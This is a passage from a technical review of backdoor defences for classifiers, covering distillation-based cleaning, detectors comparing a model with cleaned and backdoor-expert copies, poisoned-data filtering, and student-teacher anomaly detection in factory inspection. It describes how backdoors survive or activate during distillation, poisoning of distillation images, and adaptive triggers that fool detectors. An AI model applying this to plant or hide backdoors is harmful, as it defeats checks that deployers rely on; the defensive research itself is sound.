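Distillation also failed outright in some tests, which the averages don't show. Label-consistent attacks put triggers only on images that already belong to the target class, so the training labels look correct. After Neural Attention Distillation on CIFAR-10, such an attack still succeeded 52.74% of the time in Pang and colleagues' test and 44.86% in Huo and Wolter's. Li and colleagues had measured a 9.18% success rate for a closely related attack. On GTSRB, a strong striped trigger still worked 96.64% of the time.

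Part of this decline may come from how the later tests ran the method. Pang and colleagues trained every defence for 100 epochs, but Li and colleagues had found that long training makes the student overfit to its half-cleaned teacher, and suggested stopping after about five. Authors also tend to tune their own method more carefully than the baselines, and in every row the new method outperforms the older two.

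The new method from Xia and colleagues keeps the fine-tuned teacher but also compares the relations between layers. It treats the attention maps at different depths as the nodes of a graph. The edge between two nodes is the distance between their maps, once both have the same size. The student minimizes

loss = cross-entropy + node loss + edge loss + embedding loss

The node loss is essentially the same as the loss in Neural Attention Distillation. The edge loss penalizes differences between the student's edges and the teacher's, and the embedding loss compares each of the student's maps with all of the teacher's, giving more weight to related pairs. Accuracy fell by only 1.28 points, to 80.38%. The paper's main reported gain over Neural Attention Distillation is a 94.85% relative reduction in attack success, but this figure is for a single attack, whose success rate fell from 2.33% to 0.12%.

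### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Huo and Wolter's NT-ML is for a defender who trains the model on data from an untrusted source. Someone who receives a finished model can't use it. A backdoored network often still gives the true class its second-highest probability, and NT-ML relies on this. If a picture of a dog contains a trigger for "truck", the network gives "truck" the highest probability and usually gives "dog" the second-highest.

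The defender first trains one network normally, so it learns the backdoor. The defender then deletes the class named on each training label from that network's probabilities, rescales the rest to add up to 1, and trains a second network on the result. For the poisoned dog picture labelled "truck", this removes "truck" and leaves "dog" as the main answer. On CIFAR-10, this step alone lowers average attack success only from 94.43% to 78.31%. The two networks then train together on a small clean set, where the second learns from the first's probabilities and the first learns to match the second's internal features. Attack success falls to 3.30%, while accuracy falls from 91.12% to 88.02%.

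Huo and Wolter also report the share of triggered images that the cleaned network classifies correctly, which few papers do. The average was 74.34%, but it fell to 43.67% for a trigger that imitates a reflection in glass. Any label from the comparison model other than the planted one still produces a disagreement with the suspect model, but if that label is wrong, the defender doesn't learn what the image shows.

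*BeDKD* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) adds a step for text classifiers that reverses the usual comparison, treating agreement between the model and its copy as the sign of a poisoned example. The method copies the backdoored model and fine-tunes the copy on a few clean texts with deliberately wrong labels, while keeping its probabilities and internal features close to the original's. The copy loses the ability to classify ordinary text but mostly keeps the backdoor. On a clean film review, the original might give "positive" a probability of 0.95 and the copy 0.10. On a review containing the trigger, they might give 0.99 and 0.97. The method flags any text for which the average difference in class probabilities is below 0.1.

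With these settings, the test missed about 21% of poisoned examples on SST2, a set of film-review sentences, and wrongly flagged about 1% of clean ones. This is enough because the next stage needs only a few dozen poisoned examples. In that stage, a student starts as another copy of the backdoored model and alternates between imitating it on clean text and moving away from its outputs on the poisoned text. Across six attacks on SST2, average attack success fell from 95.95% to 1.79%, and accuracy rose slightly. However, the defender must have the poisoned training set.

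The same paper reports that plain distillation left average attack success at 92.91%. The student in that experiment probably also started from the backdoored weights, so distillation would have changed it little, which would explain the apparent contradiction with the image results. A defender who builds a comparison model this way will get one that agrees with the suspect model on triggered inputs.

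Distillation doesn't always remove a backdoor completely, even with a clean teacher. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026) tests this on a model that sorts images into groups without labels. The student started from the attacked model and trained for 50 epochs on clean images, about 10% of the dataset, with a teacher that never had the backdoor. Clustering accuracy recovered by 12.5 points to 85.8%, but some triggered images still ended up in the wrong groups, so the paper calls distillation a mitigation rather than a complete solution.

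### Choosing the distillation images

Hong and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that the choice of images determines whether a backdoor transfers to the student. They distilled the same ten backdoored CIFAR-10 teachers with different data. With 10,000 clean images of the kind the teachers had trained on, none of the backdoors transferred. With each of three methods that use no original data, between three and eight transferred with more than 90% attack success. For one patch trigger, attack success was 4.3% in the student distilled on clean images and 96.9% in a student distilled on synthetic images.

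The students distilled on clean images still gave the planted label on 0–17.8% of triggered images, so "none transferred" does not mean the rate was always zero. Some of these labels are probably ordinary errors, since the students also misclassified more than a fifth of clean images.

Two of the three data-free methods generate synthetic images on which teacher and student disagree as much as possible, and then train the student on them. This is efficient, because it concentrates training on what the student has not yet learned. But the student has not learned the backdoor either. Let T be the teacher, S the student, x an ordinary image and δ the trigger. A student without the backdoor ignores the trigger, so S(x + δ) = S(x), and therefore

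KL(T(x + δ) ‖ S(x + δ)) = KL(T(x + δ) ‖ S(x)) ≥ KL(T(x) ‖ S(x))

Adding the trigger increases the disagreement between teacher and student, so a search for inputs on which they disagree can find something like the trigger. A student trained on those inputs then learns the planted response from the teacher's output. An auditor might use the same search to look for triggers, provided the comparison model doesn't train on the inputs found.

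The third method cuts patches from a single large photograph. It doesn't use the teacher to choose the patches, and nobody adds a trigger to them, yet a patch trigger and a noise-like watermark trigger both transferred with over 99% success. Hong and colleagues suggest that altered patches of a real photograph can happen to resemble a noise-like trigger. Images that nobody has tampered with can therefore still activate a backdoor.

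Ordinary photographs from another source are safer but not reliable. Pang and colleagues cleaned their CIFAR-10 models with three such sets:

| Distillation images | Average attack success | Worst attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 from CIFAR-10 | 3.74% | 9.86% | 91.59% |
| 2,500 road signs | 17.99% | 83.89% | 82.59% |
| 2,500 from Tiny-ImageNet | 15.32% | 61.75% | 91.06% |
| 20,000 from 1,000 ImageNet classes | 9.71% | 22.60% | 91.99% |

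The warping attack was the worst with road signs, perhaps because simple circles and triangles resemble its effect. With Tiny-ImageNet, the worst attack used a faint noise pattern across the whole image. Adding more web photographs made three of the attacks more successful, which may be because some of the photographs contain similar noise. For a fixed number of images, spreading them over more classes tended to help. Accuracy did not reveal the problem, since the copy that kept the noise backdoor was still 92.88% accurate.

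A defender with no suitable images can use two safeguards from Hong and colleagues. The first shuffles channels in the teacher's last layers. Shuffling spoils most ordinary predictions, but a backdoor often survives because it relies on only a few channels. Training therefore gives less weight to images on which the shuffled and original teachers agree. The second safeguard searches for a small change that alters the student's outputs on most images, and trains the student to ignore it. Together they cut the patch attack's success rate from 96.9% to 0.7%, but another small trigger still worked 33.3% of the time. Accuracy fell by 3.6 points in the first case and 9.2 points in the second.

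*How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows that an attacker can implant a backdoor in the student by altering only the distillation images, even when the teacher is clean. The attack succeeds even though a clean teacher, whose outputs still favour the true class, might be expected to correct mislabelled images. It still worked at a 10% poisoning rate, and the teacher showed no sign of the backdoor. The defender therefore needs to know where the images came from, and can't rely on the suspect model to filter them.

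The defender can't measure attack success on the real backdoor without knowing its trigger, but can plant a known backdoor in a similar network, distil that network with the same images and settings, and measure how much of the backdoor survives. Several triggers are worth trying, including a small patch, faint noise and a warp, because the results above vary so much by trigger. If the known backdoors survive, the defender should change the images or the method before trusting the comparison.

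### Backdoors that survive or appear during distillation

Attackers can design a backdoor to survive distillation on clean images. One such backdoor that Lee and colleagues tested still succeeded 95–99% of the time in the student models. Testing the method only on ordinary backdoors therefore will not show how well it works against these attacks.

If the suspect model's outputs on clean images carry information about the backdoor, a copy distilled from those outputs can inherit it, and comparing the two models then finds nothing. Training more copies on the same images does not solve this, since each may inherit the backdoor. Distilling copies on different images might help. Lee and colleagues tried four alternative image sets, and with one of them the attack's success rate in the copy fell to zero. If one copy keeps the backdoor and another loses it, the two will disagree on triggered inputs,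 even though the first still agrees with the suspect model.

Other backdoors are inactive in the teacher and become active only in the student. *Taught Well Learned Ill* (Chen, Li and colleagues) reports attack success rates below 2.2% in the teacher and above 52% in the student, even with clean distillation data.

In this case the two models disagree on triggered inputs, but the suspect model gives the ordinary answer and the copy gives the planted one. A defender who assumes the copy is clean will blame the wrong model. The worst result is a false alarm if the defender keeps the suspect model in service and uses the copy only as a check, but if the defender deploys the copy, distillation will have activated the attack. To find out which model is at fault, the defender can run the disputed input through a third network, trained on trusted labelled data without the suspect model's outputs.

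## How to flag triggered inputs by comparing a classifier with its cleaned copy

Once a defender has a copy without the backdoor, the simplest detector runs the original and the copy on an image and flags the image if their labels differ. The detector's accuracy depends mostly on how thoroughly the cleaning removed the backdoor and how many ordinary images the copy gets wrong. Adding a second copy that keeps the backdoor but can no longer do the ordinary task makes the detector more accurate.

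### Comparing labels to find poisoned training images

Yoshida and Fujino treat a training image as possible poison if the suspect model and its distilled copy label it differently. False alarms come from the copy's ordinary mistakes. The suspect model trained on these very images and fits nearly all their labels, so on ordinary ones it disagrees with the copy about as often as the copy is wrong. Suppose that 500 of 50,000 training images contain a trigger. The copy is 90% accurate on ordinary images and has lost the backdoor on 95% of the triggered ones:

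- triggered images flagged: 0.95 × 500 = 475
- ordinary images flagged: 0.10 × 49,500 = 4,950

Only 9% of the flagged images contain the trigger. If the attack has a single target class, the defender can look for it by sorting the flagged images by the suspect model's label. With ten classes and mistakes spread evenly across them, the target class would stand out with 970 flagged images, compared with about 495 in every other class, and 49% of its flagged images would contain the trigger. Sorting by label fails if the planted label depends on the image's true class.

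The defender could also delete all 5,425 flagged images. That would remove about a tenth of the data, probably including many of the hard examples that are most useful for training. It would also leave 25 triggered images in the training set. Even a small remainder could matter, because 50 poisoned images in CIFAR-10 were enough to implant a backdoor that worked 80.8% of the time in *BaDExpert* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2023).

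### Making a copy that keeps only the backdoor

BaDExpert screens inputs while the model is in use. The defender needs the suspect model and a small set of clean, labelled images (2,000 in the main CIFAR-10 tests), but not the training data. The defender fine-tunes two copies of the suspect model on these images.

The *cleaned copy* trains on correctly labeled images for ten passes, starting with a high learning rate. The early steps are so large that accuracy falls to almost zero in the first pass or two. Accuracy then recovers to about 80% with 2,000 images, or 60% with 1,000, but much of the backdoor does not return.

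The *backdoor expert* trains on deliberately wrong labels. Xie and colleagues replace each label with the next class on the list, so in the road-sign example "stop" becomes "speed limit", "speed limit" becomes "warning" and "warning" becomes "stop". After one pass at a learning rate of 0.0001, accuracy on ordinary images falls by around 50 points, while the attack success rate hardly changes. Random wrong labels have much the same effect.

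The backdoor probably lasts longer because none of the fine-tuning images contains the trigger, so training never directly contradicts the link between trigger and target class. But at a learning rate of 0.001, the copy loses both the ordinary task and the backdoor. Xie and colleagues think this may be why training on wrong labels also removed backdoors in an earlier defence, SEAM. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't check whether the backdoor is still there but can measure the copy's accuracy, so they suggest choosing a learning rate that leaves accuracy at about 40%.

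The method seems to be less reliable for text classifiers. When Wu and colleagues trained their copy only on wrong labels, without keeping it close to the suspect model, the comparison missed 62% of poisoned examples on average across six attacks and wrongly flagged 14% of clean ones. They trained their copies for 20 passes instead of one, which may be why the backdoor faded.

### Scoring an input with both copies

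The suspect model first labels the input. Let c be the probability that the cleaned copy gives to that label, and b the probability that the backdoor expert gives to it. The basic score is

score = c / b

and the system rejects the input if the score is at or below a threshold α. On an ordinary input, the cleaned copy usually agrees with the suspect model and the expert doesn't, so the score is high. On a triggered input, the expert agrees and the cleaned copy doesn't, so the score is low.

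Xie and colleagues justify the ratio as a likelihood-ratio test. If c is the probability of the suspect model's label given an ordinary input, and b is its probability given an input with a trigger, then c/b measures how strongly the label supports the input being ordinary. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test with the same false positive rate detects more triggered inputs than a threshold on the likelihood ratio.

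The argument assumes that both copies are calibrated, the cleaned copy on ordinary inputs and the expert on triggered ones. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often its labels are correct. For example, 80% of the labels to which it gives a probability of 0.8 should be correct. Fine-tuning a network on a few thousand images does not ensure this, especially if the labels are wrong. The ratio also leaves out how likely the image itself is under each explanation. The lemma is therefore a good reason to try the ratio, but it does not prove that the detector is optimal.

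Xie and colleagues acknowledge the calibration problem, and their experiments use a modified score:

score = min[ c / (γb), (1 − b) / max(γ − c, 10⁻⁸) ]

where γ is 0.5 in the main tests. The first term is the original ratio divided by γ. The second is small when the expert is almost certain of the suspect model's label and the cleaned copy gives that label a probability below 0.5. This catches triggered inputs on which the cleaned copy has kept part of the backdoor.

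The table gives invented probabilities for four road signs. "Plain disagreement" is 1 − c, which uses only the cleaned copy. High values are suspicious in that column, but low values are suspicious in the last two.

| Input | Suspect model's label | c | b | Plain disagreement | c/b | Modified score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stop sign | Stop | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 9.0 | 18 |
| Very dirty stop sign | Stop | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
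| Stop sign with trigger | Speed limit | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Stop sign with trigger, backdoor partly kept | Speed limit | 0.40 | 0.999 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.01 |

For the third sign, the modified score is the smaller of 0.03/(0.5 × 0.96) ≈ 0.06 and 0.04/0.47 ≈ 0.09. The expert helps with the dirty sign. Plain disagreement ranks this sign as more suspicious than the triggered sign in the last row because the cleaned copy can't recognize it. The expert can't recognize it either, which brings the ratio back up to 3.0. Both scores that use the expert rank the two triggered signs as the most suspicious.

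### Detection results

The main test by Xie and colleagues covered 12 attacks on CIFAR-10. They count an attack as successful only if the suspect model gives the planted label and the detector accepts the input. They count a wrongly rejected ordinary image against accuracy.

| Test | Attacks | Attack success, before → after | Accuracy, before → after | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, main test | 12 | 97.2% → 5.1% | 93.2% → 92.3% | 0.990 |
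| GTSRB road signs | 7 | 98.2% → 2.0% | 96.6% → 96.5% | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 network | 8 | – | – | 0.983 |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 network | 8 | – | – | 0.985 |
| ImageNet, three networks | 5 | 92–100% → 0–4.9% | falls by 0.1 points | 0.999–1.000 |

The first four rows are averages. On CIFAR-10, the lowest AUROC for any attack was 0.961, and the highest remaining attack success rate was 16.3%, for an attack that generates a different trigger for each image. On WaNet, the warping attack that was hard to remove by distillation, the detector had an AUROC of 0.997 and caught more than 97% of triggered images at a false positive rate below 1%. The ImageNet tests used only about 6,000 clean images, or 0.5% of the training set, and included a vision transformer, while the other tests used convolutional networks.

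The main advantage over replacing the suspect model with a cleaned one is a smaller loss of accuracy. In the same CIFAR-10 test, Neural Attention Distillation left a similar attack success rate of 6.7% but lowered accuracy by 7.2 points. BaDExpert lowered it by 0.9 points, because the suspect model still labels every input that the detector accepts. The cleaned copy's mistakes cause harm only when they lead the detector to reject an input.

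Xie and colleagues also tested two detectors that need no second model. STRIP overlays other images on the input and measures how uncertain the suspect model becomes. SCALE-UP multiplies the pixel values and checks whether the label stays the same. Both did well on a simple patch trigger, with AUROCs of 0.991 for STRIP and 0.964 for SCALE-UP, but fell to 0.498 and 0.663 on WaNet. Across all 12 attacks, they averaged 0.702 and 0.835. Altering the input may be enough to detect a conspicuous patch, but the extra copies provide much more information about subtle triggers. BaDExpert also needs fewer runs per input. It runs three networks once each, while STRIP was set to overlay 100 images and SCALE-UP to rescale the input five times. However, storing the extra networks may take too much memory on a small device.

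In the main CIFAR-10 test, Xie and colleagues set each threshold so that the detector wrongly rejected 1% of ordinary images. The 0.9-point accuracy loss follows almost directly from that choice. If triggers are rare, most alarms at this rate will be false. A real defender has to set the threshold without knowing the attack. With one fixed threshold for every CIFAR-10 attack, attack success stayed below 20% and accuracy fell by no more than 5 points.

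They also suggest setting the threshold at the lowest 1% of scores on the clean set. But both copies have trained on that set, so the system would reject more than 1% of new ordinary inputs. It is safer to set the threshold on clean images held back from training or, as Xie and colleagues also propose, on ordinary inputs that a person has checked while the model is in service.

### How well the cleaned copy works alone

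Xie and colleagues also tested each copy separately. Against Blend, an attack that lays a faint picture over the whole image, disagreement between the classifier and its cleaned copy gave an AUROC of 0.964. The backdoor expert alone gave 0.968, and the two copies together gave 0.992.

The cleaned copy needs more clean data than the expert. Its AUROC was above 0.95 with more than 1,000 clean images and below 0.90 with fewer, while the expert's stayed at about 0.95. The combination's AUROC was 0.951 with 400 images, 0.912 with 200 and 0.729 with 100, so the expert may do better alone when there is very little clean data.

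Xie and colleagues also replaced the fine-tuned copy with copies cleaned by other methods, and this comparison gives the best evidence of when plain disagreement works. Neural Cleanse and MOTH reconstruct a likely trigger and train the model to resist it. The table covers the same 12 attacks on CIFAR-10.

| Cleaning method | Average attack success after cleaning | AUROC of copy alone, average | AUROC of copy alone, worst attack | Average AUROC with expert |
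|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Attention Distillation | 6.7% | 0.970 | 0.926 | 0.988 |
| Neural Cleanse | 29.6% | 0.886 | 0.527 | 0.987 |
| MOTH | 34.9% | 0.805 | 0.321 | 0.966 |
| Fine-pruning | 65.2% | 0.586 | 0.002 | 0.963 |

Plain disagreement with a distilled copy detected triggered inputs well, averaging 0.970 compared with SCALE-UP's 0.835. Its worst result was 0.926, even though the copies had lost about 7 points of accuracy. A copy can evidently make many ordinary mistakes and still be useful, provided it gives the planted label less probability than it gives most ordinary labels.

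With fine-pruned copies, detection depended on whether pruning had disabled the backdoor. Pruning reduced WaNet's success rate to 2.6%, and disagreement then detected triggered inputs with an AUROC of 0.973. A simple patch attack still succeeded 100% of the time after pruning, and the AUROC was 0.101.

An AUROC far below 0.5 means that the detector ranks triggered inputs as less suspicious than ordinary ones. This happens because the copy keeps the backdoor and remains very confident of the planted label, while pruning makes it less confident of ordinary labels. The 0.002 in the table comes from an attack that replaces part of the network with a ready-made backdoor, which pruning also left intact. After a failed cleaning, inspecting the inputs with the most disagreement can therefore be worse than choosing inputs at random, because the defender will mostly see ordinary inputs and miss the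 triggered ones.

Adding the expert fixed most of these cases. For the patch attack, it raised the AUROC from 0.101 to 1.000, because the expert also recognized the planted label and had lost much of its ability to do the ordinary task. With a fine-pruned copy and the attack that varies its trigger from image to image, however, the AUROC was still only 0.666.

With a well-cleaned copy, the improvement in AUROC from 0.970 to 0.988 could matter a lot at a strict threshold. If the scores of ordinary and triggered inputs followed normal curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.970 would correspond to catching about 63% of triggered inputs at a 1% false positive rate, and 0.988 to about 81%. The real scores cluster near the extremes, so the actual rates are probably higher. The expert still looks worth the extra run when false alarms are a serious problem.

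### Results against attackers who adapt

Xie and colleagues also ran seven tests meant to make the detector fail. In six of them, its AUROC was between 0.923 and 0.996. The lowest, 0.923, was for natural triggers, which are patterns that a model has learned from ordinary data without tampering. The detector can therefore correctly flag an input that triggers the model even when nobody has attacked the model.

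A weaker trigger didn't help the attacker much. As Xie and colleagues made the Blend picture fainter, the attack stopped working before the detector did, and the detector's AUROC stayed above 0.97 whenever the attack succeeded more than 20% of the time.

The remaining test was an attack tailored to BaDExpert. The detector's AUROC averaged 0.870 over eight settings when the model had a patch backdoor, which Xie and colleagues cite in their main text as evidence of considerable resilience. With a Blend backdoor, the average was 0.576, barely above chance. In the worst setting, the AUROC was 0.364, while the attack worked 96.7% of the time. The evasive triggers were stronger and easier to see, which may stop an attacker if a person looks at the images but probably won't in an automated service. I would not rely on this detector against an attacker who knows how it works and can choose the trigger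 freely.

### Models that learn the backdoor before the task

A defender who has the poisoned training set can instead look for poisoned images with a model that learns little besides the backdoor. A trigger is usually much simpler than the shape of a dog or a truck, so a network may learn it early in training, and a very small network may not have the capacity to learn much else. If a briefly trained or very small network is confident of an image's training label, the image may contain a trigger.

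*Learning from Distinction* (2024) uses this difference to train a new classifier. A low-capacity teacher model guides a larger student through weights that change during training. The student trains on the poisoned data but should end up without the backdoor. The attack success rate fell to 0.67% on CIFAR-10, 6.14% on GTSRB and 1.42% on a subset of ImageNet, with accuracy losses of less than 1, 3 and 1 percentage points, respectively.

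Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, make the detection step explicit. Their method, HARVEY, deliberately trains a strongly backdoored reference model and scores each training image with

loss = C · (1 − p)

where p is the probability that the reference model gives to the image's training label, and C is a constant. Apart from the constant, this is 1 minus the model's confidence in a label, the same calculation as plain disagreement. But here a low value marks the poison. HARVEY sets the threshold at C/2, so it treats an image as poisoned if p is above 0.5. For a triggered stop sign labelled "speed limit", the reference model might give that label a probability of 0.98. For an ordinary stop sign labelled "stop", it might give 0.10.

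The method needs no clean data, because it builds the reference model in stages:

1. The defender trains an ordinary model on the whole dataset for 20 passes and selects the half of the images with the lowest loss. Most of the poison should be in this half.
2. A new reference model learns from the selected half and unlearns the other. The defender scores the full dataset again, selects a more heavily poisoned subset and repeats the process. The split becomes stable after about ten rounds.
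3. By then, the reference model also gives the target label to many ordinary images of the target class. The defender uses the reference model from the first round, which still knows something of the ordinary task, to recover them.
4. The defender trains a final model on the images that remain.

Zhao and Wressnegger tested their defence against six attacks and report a success rate below 2% for every attack. They also compared four other defences that work without clean data, and none stopped every attack. They argue that a backdoored reference model separates poisoned images from clean ones better than a clean model can, because learning a backdoor is much easier than learning the real task from poisoned data.

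However, most of their attacks poisoned 10% of the training set, while many of Xie and colleagues' attacks poisoned only 0.3%. Selecting half of the images can at most double the share of poison, to 20% or 0.6%. At the lower rate, the first reference model would train on at least 99.4% ordinary images and might learn the easiest of those instead of the backdoor. On a dataset with no poison, it would have only ordinary images to learn. A defender should therefore run the method on a dataset known to be clean and count how many images it removes.

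*PSBD* (2024) looks for poisoned training images without a second round of training. It compares the suspect model's confidence with and without dropout, which switches off a random selection of neurons. This takes only a few extra runs of the model, so it is a sensible baseline for deciding whether to build a cleaned copy.

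## How to flag anomalous inputs with a student trained only on normal data

A defender looking for triggers wants a comparison model that matches the suspect model on all ordinary inputs. A factory looking for defective products can use a much narrower student, trained to match a teacher only on images of good products. The factory expects the two models to disagree on a scratch or a dent because the student never learned to match the teacher on defects. Neither model is under suspicion, so their disagreement is evidence about the input.

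### A fixed teacher and several students

Bergmann, Fauser and colleagues (2019), in *Uninformed Students*, developed this design for factory inspection. It has three stages:

1. A teacher trains on random crops from ImageNet, which shows far more kinds of objects than any factory makes. It learns to reproduce the features of a larger image classifier, and describes the small square around each pixel with 128 numbers. Its weights then stay fixed.
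2. Several students with the teacher's architecture start from different random weights. Each trains to reproduce the teacher's features on defect-free images of one product.
3. For a new image, the detector scores each pixel by how badly the students predict the teacher's features and how much the students differ from one another.

Let t be the teacher's features at one pixel, rescaled so that each number has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the training images. Let sᵢ be the output of student i. Each student minimizes ‖sᵢ − t‖², averaged over all pixels. With M students whose average output is s̄, the two parts of the score are

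e = ‖s̄ − t‖²

v = (1/M) Σᵢ ‖sᵢ‖² − ‖s̄‖²

The regression error e compares the students with the teacher. The variance v compares the students only with one another. To put the two on the same scale, Bergmann and colleagues measure the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each on held-out images without defects, and compute

score = (e − μₑ)/σₑ + (v − μᵥ)/σᵥ

The table gives an invented example with three students and two features instead of 128. The example assumes μₑ = 0.25, σₑ = 0.20, μᵥ = 0.05 and σᵥ = 0.03.

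| Pixel | Teacher | Students | e | v | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (1.0, 0.5) | (0.9, 0.2), (0.6, 0.4), (0.6, 0.0) | 0.18 | 0.05 | −0.5 |
| Scratched | (2.0, −1.0) | (0.5, 0.3), (1.1, 0.0), (0.2, 0.6) | 3.65 | 0.20 | 22 |

On the scratched pixel, the students' average is (0.6, 0.3), so e = 1.4² + 1.3² = 3.65. The variance is 0.65 − 0.45 = 0.20. The two terms of the score are then 17 and 5.

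A factory usually needs a decision about the whole image, and later methods often use the highest pixel score as the image's score. The threshold should then be based on the highest pixel score in each good image, not on the scores of individual pixels. A threshold with a 1% false positive rate per pixel would flag about 655 of the 65,536 pixels in an average good 256 by 256 image.

### Results on MVTec AD

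MVTec AD, the standard test for these detectors, has 5,354 images covering ten kinds of object, five textures and 73 types of defect, according to the survey *Unveiling the Unseen* (2023). Bergmann and colleagues measured how much of each defective region their detector covered, averaged over thresholds that gave a per-pixel false positive rate of up to 30%. A perfect detector scores 1. Theirs scored 0.857, and the best older method they tested scored 0.790.

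The result depended on the size of the square that the networks use to describe each pixel. Going from 17-pixel to 65-pixel squares raised the score for cables from 0.671 to 0.865 but lowered it for wood from 0.943 to 0.725. A small scratch barely changes the features of a large square, so the students still predict them well, while a small square can't show that a printed label is missing. Combining three sizes raised the average score to 0.914.

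The students added much less when the anomaly was a whole unfamiliar object. In one test, they were trained on a single class of CIFAR-10 photographs and tested on flagging the other nine. Their AUROC was 0.820, compared with 0.819 for measuring the distance to the nearest training image in the teacher's feature space, which requires no students. This simple baseline is worth trying first when building such a detector.

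### Why narrow training works, even with a random teacher

The method relies on a defect changing the teacher's features in a way the student doesn't reproduce. The teacher's broad training makes its features more likely to change, and the student's narrow training makes it less likely to reproduce the change. Narrow training probably also reduces disagreement on normal images, since one product photographed under fixed lighting is much easier to learn than the thousand classes of ImageNet.

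The teacher doesn't have to know anything for the student's error to measure familiarity. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, used a teacher with random weights that never trained. They wanted game-playing agents to explore, so they rewarded an agent for reaching screens on which a student predicted the random network badly:

bonus = ‖student(x) − random teacher(x)‖²

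The student trains on the screens the agent has already seen, so the bonus shrinks as a screen becomes familiar. The best agent trained with this bonus often found 22 of the 24 rooms in the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which rewards are hard to find. In a separate test on handwritten digits, the student trained on a mixture of zeros and one other digit, and its error on new images of that other digit fell as the digit's share of the training set grew.

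Burda and colleagues list four reasons why a student may predict badly:

- it has seen too few similar examples
- the target is partly random
- the student lacks information or capacity
- training fails to find the best student

Only the first cause of disagreement indicates an unfamiliar input. Using a fixed teacher with an architecture that the student can reproduce rules out the second and third. The fourth remains, and it is the same optimization problem that kept the student models in Stanton and colleagues' work from matching their teachers on ordinary photographs.

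The method also has some theoretical support. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (2026) connects the student's error, in the limit of infinitely wide networks, to two established measures of uncertainty: the spread of predictions among independently trained networks and, with a specially designed teacher, the exact Bayesian uncertainty. Real networks are finite, so this result makes the method more plausible but doesn't guarantee that it works on a given input.

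A random teacher is hard to use. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) points out that the method depends on how the developer initializes the random network, and the signal fades as the student learns to generalize. Burda and colleagues note that inputs need careful rescaling, because a frozen network can't adapt to their scale and its outputs may hardly vary. A random network may also respond too weakly to a small scratch, which is a good reason to use a pretrained teacher for inspection.

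### When the student matches the teacher on defects

A student that generalizes too well reproduces the teacher's features even on defects it has never seen, so the detector misses them. This is called overgeneralization. Burda and colleagues considered the extreme case, in which the student copies the teacher perfectly on every input, and reported that ordinary training did not generalize this far in their digit experiment. However, a less complete copy can still cause the detector to miss a subtle defect, such as a faint scratch.

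Jiang, Cao and Shen (2025), in *A Masked Reverse Knowledge Distillation Method Incorporating Global and Local Information*, blame the similarity between the student's input and its target output. If the two are nearly the same, the student can learn to copy local texture, including scratches, without learning what the product should look like. Researchers have tried three main remedies.

**A bottleneck.** In *Anomaly Detection via Reverse Distillation from One-Class Embedding* (2022), the student never receives the image. The teacher turns the image into features at several depths, and a bottleneck compresses them into a compact code. The student works backwards from the code, rebuilding the teacher's deep features first and its shallow ones last. The bottleneck and the student train together on normal images, so the code has little reason to carry the details of a scratch. The student should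 then fill in normal features where the scratch is. The score at each position is the sum over layers of

1 − cos(teacher's features, student's features)

which is 0 when the two lists of features point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles.

The bottleneck does not always help. *MADJEPA* (Stoian, Croitoru and colleagues, 2026) compares reverse distillation with other detectors on six medical image datasets. Two of those detectors are older designs in which the student receives the image directly, and reverse distillation beat both on only two of the six datasets. On brain scans, its AUROC was 0.895, against 0.830 and 0.815 for the older designs. On chest X-rays, it was 0.676, against 0.729 and 0.820. Perhaps healthy chests vary in ways that the bottleneck also removes.

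**Masking and repair.** Jiang and colleagues keep the bottleneck but train the student on a task it can't solve by copying its input. They blend patches from other normal images into a normal image, give the student the teacher's features of the altered image, and train it to produce the features of the original. They also hide random positions in the student's own features, which a small extra network must fill in from neighbouring positions. Their AUROC on MVTec AD was 0.989, while another paper's table gives 0.984 for plain reverse distillation.

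Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Reconstruction and Repair for Multi-class Industrial Anomaly Detection*, measured what each part of such a method contributes. They started from Dinomaly, a recent form of reverse distillation built from transformers, and tested it on Real-IAD, a large set of images of 30 products:

| Training | AUROC, whole images | Average precision, pixels |
|---|---|---|
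| Dinomaly | 0.893 | 42.8% |
| With random masking of features | 0.896 | 44.4% |
| With repair of artificial defects | 0.910 | 39.3% |
| With both | 0.910 | 37.1% |
| With both and a network that outlines defects | 0.913 | 54.0% |

Average precision summarizes what fraction of the flagged pixels are really defective as the threshold varies. Repairing artificial defects gave most of the improvement in finding defective images, and masking added almost nothing. Repair alone made the outlines of the defects less accurate, until Wang and colleagues trained another network to draw them. This student no longer sees only normal data, so the result may depend on how closely the artificial defects resemble real ones.

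*Asymmetric Student-Teacher Networks for Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2022) argues that a student and teacher with similar architectures behave too much alike on anomalies. Its teacher is a normalizing flow, a network that can be run backwards to recover its input exactly, so two different inputs never give the same output. The student is an ordinary network, which should imitate the teacher poorly outside the training data.

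*Generalist Multi-Class Anomaly Detection via Distillation to Two Heterogeneous Student Networks* (Park, Seo and Kim, 2025) trains two students with the same teacher. One is a decoder that rebuilds local features, as in reverse distillation. The other is an encoder that receives the whole image and matches only the teacher's summary of it at each layer. Matching a few summaries gives the encoder less opportunity to copy than matching every patch would. The table shows the paper's AUROCs.

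| Student | MVTec AD | MVTec LOCO | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder | 0.996 | 0.825 | 0.710 |
| Encoder | 0.966 | 0.792 | 0.977 |
| Both | 0.997 | 0.861 | 0.978 |

The decoder student is better at finding small defects, and the encoder student is far better at recognizing unfamiliar objects in CIFAR-10. The pair clearly beats either student alone on MVTec LOCO, which contains both scratches and misplaced parts. The way their errors are combined seems to matter little. Park and colleagues multiply two transformed errors, but simply adding the errors gave 0.997, 0.857 and 0.979.

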